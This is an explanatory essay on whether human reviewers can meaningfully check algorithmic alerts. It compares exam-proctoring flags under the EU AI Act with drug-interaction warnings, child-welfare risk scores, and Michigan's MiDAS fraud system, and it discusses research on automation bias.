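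These definitions include human review, but they would also cover an instructor who opened only one recording in ten. The draft covers auditors' responsibilities in a separate chapter. Under its guiding principles, organizations should evaluate their tools and demonstrate that the tools work as intended before using them in a test. The draft uses "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements.

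The standards are voluntary, and the ATP and the National College Testing Association did not independently verify the judgments in them. The working group included employees of Proctorio, Honorlock and Examity as well as several university testing staff, and one of its chairs runs the vendor ProctorFree. The vendor members know how the products work, but vendors have little reason to demand review that their customers would find too expensive. Non-members, including students who want to cite the standards at a hearing, have to pay $19.95 for the final text.

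### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of proctoring software because Annex III classifies AI systems meant to monitor students and detect prohibited behavior during tests as high-risk. Software is probably covered even if its vendor says it only flags behavior and never decides whether a student cheated, because the Annex describes detecting the behavior. Canvas quiz logs probably aren't covered, since Canvas doesn't intend them for identifying cheating and a simple record of page visits may not count as AI. A student accused on the basis of a log might therefore have less protection than one flagged by a camera.

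Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness probably won't be enough, since teaching people about the errors this bias causes reduced only one of the two kinds in the NASA experiment.

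Article 26 requires organizations that use the systems, here universities, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A European university that made training optional, as Chico State in California does, would struggle to meet this requirement. The AUAS model comes closer because its reviewers had training and a protocol. A reviewer who must forward every session above a certain score lacks the authority to oversee the software.

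The EU AI Act doesn't require universities to corroborate a flag before referring a student, or specify how much of a recording someone must watch. For remote biometric identification, which recognizes people at a distance, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article has no similar requirement for exam flags.

These duties on high-risk systems do not yet apply to proctoring software. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU amended the Act with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The amendment took effect on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* both give December 2,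 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems. European universities therefore have 16 more months to find and train reviewers.

### Cheating that a camera can't show

The main objection to corroboration rules is that they favor students whose cheating leaves no visible evidence, as with the virtual machines at Twente. Smart glasses could make cheating even harder to see, because a student can read answers on the lenses while appearing to look at the exam. In Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026), an assessment expert warned that wearable AI had dealt a death blow to exams in their current form. The expert called a case in New Zealand "the tip of the iceberg" and said that banning the technology would not solve the problem.

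A corroboration rule matters when a student does something odd, such as pausing for the same length of time before every answer, and the recording doesn't show why. The instructor may then have to drop the case even if the suspicion is correct. The rule makes no difference if the glasses never cause a flag, because the instructor has nothing to report.

The risk of punishing honest students depends on how often a university's software flags them. In the 10,000-session example, if the software flagged 10 percent of honest sessions, a university that punished every student whose flag was upheld would punish about two honest students for every cheater. At 1 percent, it would punish about one honest student for every five cheaters, which some people might accept. Universities seldom know their software's rate, so they have good reason to require more evidence.

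Smart glasses also make flags weaker evidence. Suppose half of the 200 cheaters in the example switch to glasses, and the software flags none of those who switch. Correct flags fall from 160 to 80 while the 980 false flags remain, so the share of flags that are correct drops from 14 to about 8 percent. As skilled cheaters move to methods the software can't detect, a flagged student is more likely to be honest, so relaxing the rule would mostly harm honest students.

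Instructors can instead change the assessment. McMaster advises them to consider take-home exams, projects, reflections, group work and online discussions before choosing proctoring. But AI can help with most of these, and the scores from Roberto Serrano's take-home midterm at Brown suggest how badly an unsupervised exam can go. In a supervised room, an invigilator can at least look at a student's glasses, which nobody can do through a webcam. But supervised exams require money and staff time, and they may exclude students who enrolled online because they can't travel.

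Southern Utah University's *Process Checklist for Suspected Academic Misconduct* bars instructors from shifting the burden of proof by asking an accused student to complete a similar task to prove their innocence. This protects nervous students from having to pass a second exam under suspicion, but it also prevents oral checks that could detect some of the cheating cameras miss. For example, a student who copied from smart glasses may not be able to explain the answer.

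An instructor could avoid the conflict by making the oral check part of the exam and announcing it beforehand. Ten minutes with each of 150 students would take 25 hours, compared with the 45 hours needed to watch the top 20 percent of 90-minute recordings in full. Checking 30 randomly chosen students would take five hours but would miss most of the cheaters. A student who couldn't explain an answer would lose marks for not understanding it, and the instructor wouldn't need to prove where the answer came from. Students who speak poorly under pressure or in a second language would need accommodations.

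False accusations can also do lasting harm that missed cheating often doesn't. A student whom the university wrongly finds responsible may carry the record into applications for jobs and further study. If an instructor drops a case for lack of evidence, the student still has to pass the next supervised exam, and the instructor can change how the course tests everyone. Missed cheating can still do lasting damage, especially in fields such as nursing, where an unqualified graduate may hurt patients. The university has a strong reason to pay for supervised exams in those courses, but an unexplained glance is no stronger evidence against a nursing student than against anyone else.

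## What the exam case shares with other human checks on algorithmic alerts

Hospitals, child protection agencies and benefits offices, like universities, let software raise an alert and leave a person to judge it. Researchers have measured some of these checks more thoroughly than they have measured exam review.

### Doctors who dismiss most warnings

When a doctor orders a drug through an electronic record system, software can check it against the patient's other medicines and warn of harmful combinations. The doctor can change the order or override the warning, often with a stock reason such as "Will monitor." *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8 percent of these warnings. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4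 to 95.7 percent. The review is a preprint that hasn't passed peer review, but an earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a higher rate, 90 percent.

Doctors who override a warning aren't always ignoring it, though these doctors look a lot like the Iowa instructors who left most of their alerts unreviewed. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined a Saudi hospital where doctors overrode 6,551 of 7,098 warnings in 2020. In 33 percent of the overrides, doctors said they would monitor the patient as recommended, and in another 27.1 percent they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. If the doctors meant it, about 60 percent of the overrides followed the warning's advice, but they may have clicked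 whatever reason closed the window fastest.

In studies that judged whether overrides were appropriate, the inappropriate share ranged from 3.2 percent to over 90 percent, so they don't settle the matter. Hospitals often blame overrides on alert fatigue, in which people dismiss alerts because they get too many or too many irrelevant ones. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of alert fatigue. They argue that a high override rate doesn't establish fatigue. In one study they discuss, doctors wrongly overrode drug-interaction warnings more often than any other kind, though they overrode some other kinds more often overall. Doctors with alert fatigue would probably have dismissed every kind at a similar rate, so these doctors may have underestimated drug-interaction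 warnings instead.

It is also unclear how much the warnings help patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. The warnings modestly changed what doctors prescribed, but the reduction in harmful interactions was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.86, confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). The interval includes both a substantial benefit and some harm.

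### Call workers who corrected wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, software has given most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on how likely the children are to be removed from home or reported again. If the estimated risk of removal is high enough, the software labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, but a worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

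Some of the scores were wrong for a time because database queries returned zeros for families that had records. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to study whether workers noticed the errors. They had data on 11,802 reports from before and after the software was introduced, and could recalculate the score each worker should have seen.

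Workers investigated 66 percent of all reports labeled mandatory and 57 percent of those labeled mandatory by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, and for 15 percent of the other families they visited in that range. This suggests the workers had good reason for concern, although the investigators belonged to the same system and may have shared its assumptions.

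The workers are useful models for exam reviewers only if they also caught scores that were too high, which correspond to false flags, and the evidence for that is weaker. Outside the highest band, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable correction of inflated scores. Even in that band, workers investigated more than half of the families with a mistaken label. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, since workers investigated about 45 percent of all reports.

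De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the workers' partial success to having information besides the score, having time to look at it, and having learned to judge reports before the software existed. The workers had the caller's account and the county's own records, which included the correct version of data the software had misread. The researchers couldn't test these explanations separately, and they wondered whether workers hired after the software arrived would do as well.

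### Fraud findings that nobody caught

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency relied on a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud. People faced penalties, lost tax refunds and had money taken from their wages, according to the public broadcaster WKAR (2017). When the state first rechecked 22,427 of the findings, it rejected 20,965 (93 percent), according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

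*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, August 2017) gives the full results. The agency rechecked 62,784 cases in which the accused person hadn't appealed. The computer had decided 40,195 of them by itself, and the agency reversed 85 percent of these. In the other 22,589, the computer had started the case and then referred it to an investigator. The agency reversed 44 percent of those, so almost 10,000 findings had been mistaken even though an investigator had been involved.

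The lower figure may mean that investigators caught some errors, but the agency didn't assign cases to them at random, so the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. The agency also described the investigators' role only as "further review or action," which could mean anything from a careful inquiry to just signing off.

The agency said that most of the people whose cases were reversed had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. In other cases, employers had reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later discovered that people hadn't earned those wages in the weeks they claimed benefits. Someone who lost a job halfway through a quarter could receive both wages and benefits in that quarter without breaking any rule. An instructor who treats an accurate flag for looking down as proof of cheating makes a similar mistake.

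The California bar exam had a similar rate of false alarms, but a better outcome for most people. Unlike Michigan, the bar had the flags checked again before it found anyone responsible. According to EFF, more than 3,000 test takers, over a third of the total, were flagged. Further review cleared 98 percent of them, leaving 47 under suspicion. ExamSoft, which ran the proctoring, had told the Senate that human proctors reviewed the videos and that a second person reviewed any discrepancies. EFF asked why, if that was so, nearly all the flags were still false.

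### Between ignoring and accepting

A doctor who dismisses a serious warning and an investigator who approves a false fraud finding make opposite mistakes, so a remedy for one can worsen the other. Ordering staff to take alerts more seriously might help in a hospital but would have been dangerous in Michigan. De-Arteaga and colleagues contrast automation bias with algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a tool's advice after seeing it make mistakes. According to them, researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where a person could in principle discover the right answer, and aversion in forecasting, where nobody can be sure. Exam review is a kind of diagnosis, because the student either cheated or didn't. That fits with Duolingo's proctors accepting so many planted alerts, but it doesn't explain the instructors who never look at flags.

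Effort is a simpler explanation for much of this behavior. A doctor who overrides a warning can carry on with the order, and an instructor who ignores a flag avoids writing a report. In Michigan, by contrast, a fraud finding stood unless somebody reversed it. In Allegheny County, workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline a "mandatory" investigation, and the share of these high-risk reports they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent after the county introduced the software. No study compares these settings directly, but in each one people leaned toward the response that took less work.

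The share of alerts that are false may matter more than the total number. The 2024 meta-analysis found high override rates even after hospitals had adjusted their systems to produce far fewer warnings. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false warnings can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also miss warnings that could prevent harm. If a university halves its flags but the same proportion are false, instructors have less work but no more reason to trust the remaining flags.

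More specific warnings seem to get more attention. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process the drugs. Prescribers accepted 1,479 of 2,361 warnings, or 63 percent. They accepted 96 percent in emergency care but 43 percent in rheumatology, where these painkillers are a routine treatment. The reviews covered different warnings, so the higher rate may have causes other than the genetic information.

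**Access to other information** can push reviewers either way. In the same data, prescribers accepted only 40 percent of the warnings for patients who had already had one of these painkillers, compared with 96 percent of the rest. A doctor who knows that a patient took the drug without trouble has a reason to override the warning, though not always a good one. In Allegheny County, other information mainly helped workers see that a score was too low. An instructor who opens the recording but doesn't check the exam's rules has little information to weigh against the flag.

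Lack of time affects both errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on automated advice. Instructors who are short of time may also skip the review. Shortening the queue would help with both problems only if reviewers used the saved time on the remaining cases.

Making people accountable can reduce automation bias, according to research De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. Reminding people of their responsibility had no significant effect in the personnel study described earlier, so it may matter whether reviewers actually have to explain their decisions. It also matters which decisions they have to explain. Allegheny County required approval for dismissing its strongest alerts, which discourages reviewers from ignoring alerts but can also discourage them from correcting mistaken ones. Universities usually ask for reasons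 only when an instructor refers a student, so an instructor can usually ignore every flag without explaining why. Asking instructors to explain a sample of both referrals and dismissals would avoid favoring either decision.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) that such policies can make matters worse. Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasize that a person must keep discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining "meaningful" precisely.

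Green first argues that people can't reliably do the checking these policies require. They follow wrong advice, and when they override advice, they often do so in the wrong cases. London police thought a face recognition system's matches were right three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of the algorithm's output don't reliably help, since they can make people trust wrong recommendations more.

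Green concludes that an oversight requirement makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and moves the blame from the officials who bought it to the employee who used it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false face match, the companies behind the system blamed the human operators. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work," although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

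Proctoring gives Green's argument plenty of support. Vendors advertise detection, then say the instructor is responsible when a flag is wrong. Ontario's privacy commissioner considered McMaster's human oversight appropriate, although the university had seldom reviewed the recordings. Michigan kept MiDAS after the scandal and added a requirement for human verification, according to Government Technology. Because 44 percent of the findings referred to investigators had also failed to hold up, the new requirement guaranteed little unless investigators changed how they worked.

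Green describes a paradox in which institutions adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, then ask the same people to catch the algorithms' mistakes. This part of the argument fits exams less well, because universities mostly buy proctoring software when nobody can watch 150 recordings, and they needn't believe it judges a glance better than an instructor would. Checking one marked clip can also be easier than watching the whole exam.

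Green also argues that some uses of algorithms would be unjust even if reviewers corrected every error, and that effective oversight could make those uses harder to oppose. For example, a student who objects to a university recording their bedroom still has that objection after a reviewer clears them.

### Evidence that review can work

The best evidence that human review shouldn't be dismissed outright comes from a randomized trial in another American child protection agency. In *Better Together?* (2025, latest version February 2026), Grimon and Mills studied teams of about five workers who met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could consult a risk score from 1 to 20. They consulted it in at least 73 percent of those decisions and were free to disregard it.

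In a sample of 4,681, children in the group whose teams had the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group. The teams investigated about 30 percent of families, the same share as before, and didn't investigate more of those with high scores. They seem to have chosen better among the complicated cases. Their meeting notes suggest that the score, which summarized a family's history, let them pay more attention to the current allegation and to what had changed at home.

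Grimon and Mills also estimated that the teams would have done worse by following the score automatically. They couldn't test this directly because letting the algorithm decide alone was neither legal nor practical. Their estimate that the score halved several disparities in harm between groups of children was not statistically significant at the usual thresholds.

The trial is strong evidence against the view that people can't use algorithmic advice well. It counts less against Green, who mentions the Allegheny findings and leaves room for well-tested collaborations. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show by experiment that people can oversee it, publish the evidence, get public approval, and then keep monitoring the results. A trial like this one is close to what he asks for. The remaining disagreement is over what to assume when there is no such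 evidence, and Green would assume that the oversight doesn't work.

That seems the safer assumption for exam proctoring. The child protection teams combined a summary of old records with a new allegation that the algorithm hadn't used, while an exam reviewer often has little besides the footage that produced the flag. Duolingo's revised guidelines helped, but its trained proctors still accepted many of the planted alerts. The EU's AI Act will require oversight by competent people, but a university could conclude that its staff were competent without testing them on a false flag.

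### Lessons that transfer from exams

Any institution that relies on reviewers can measure how many alerts they review, as the Iowa auditors did. In Michigan, the agency would also have needed to know what its investigators had looked at. Government Technology reported that, according to agency records, officials should have known about a data problem more than a year before they stopped using MiDAS without human intervention. In hospitals, a doctor's click shows only that the warning appeared on the screen. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often people respond appropriately to alerts and watching for a significant, lasting fall in that rate. A university could adapt this by having a second person judge a sample of the flags that instructors dismissed or upheld.

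Testing reviewers with known false alerts is also useful outside education. The fault in Allegheny County accidentally tested reviewers this way, but De-Arteaga and colleagues note that doing so deliberately would be unethical. An agency that planted false scores in live reports could leave a child in danger. It could use closed cases instead, as Duolingo did. A benefits office could mix old claims it knows to be honest into its investigators' work, provided it sent the claimants no letters.

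**Requiring evidence outside the alert** makes most sense when acting on the alert means punishing someone. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Michigan's governor was expected to sign a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by computer. The same rule would be dangerous for an allergy warning, because a doctor who disregarded the warning until there was independent proof could harm the patient, while choosing another drug may have little downside. Child welfare is in between. A visit can distress a family, but it is also how an agency gathers the evidence it would need before doing anything more serious.

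### Where exam review is different

Instructors seldom learn whether they judged a flag correctly. Allegheny County, by contrast, could see whether an investigator sent out by a call worker opened a case, and Grimon and Mills could link decisions to hospital records. An instructor who dismisses a flag will probably never find out whether the student cheated, and one who upholds it may get a confession that proves little. Years of reviewing can therefore make instructors more confident without making them more accurate. Planted flags are more valuable in exams because their correct answers are known, unlike those of ordinary cases.

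Instructors also know the person they are judging, while call workers usually have only the report and the records. A benefits office could hide claimants' names from its investigators to reduce prejudice, but hiding students' names from instructors would also remove the knowledge that makes them useful reviewers.

Reviewing is the job of call workers and Duolingo's proctors, but instructors do it on top of teaching and marking, so a procedure that works for professional reviewers may fail with instructors. Doctors are in a similar position, because warnings reach them while they are doing other work. However, a hospital can show a warning before the doctor completes the order, whereas an instructor can leave an exam flag unopened until grades are due.

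An accused student can respond to a flag, whereas in the agency Grimon and Mills studied, families whose reports the teams didn't pursue often never learned that anyone had reported them. A student's explanation may correct more errors than a second look at the video, but the student has to know about the flag. In Michigan, the auditor general found that judges upheld only 8 percent of the computer's fraud findings that people appealed. But only 4,955 of the cases from those two years went through appeals, while in 62,784 nobody appealed. A university that waits for students to object would probably hear from few of them, so the instructor should ask for an explanation before making a referral.
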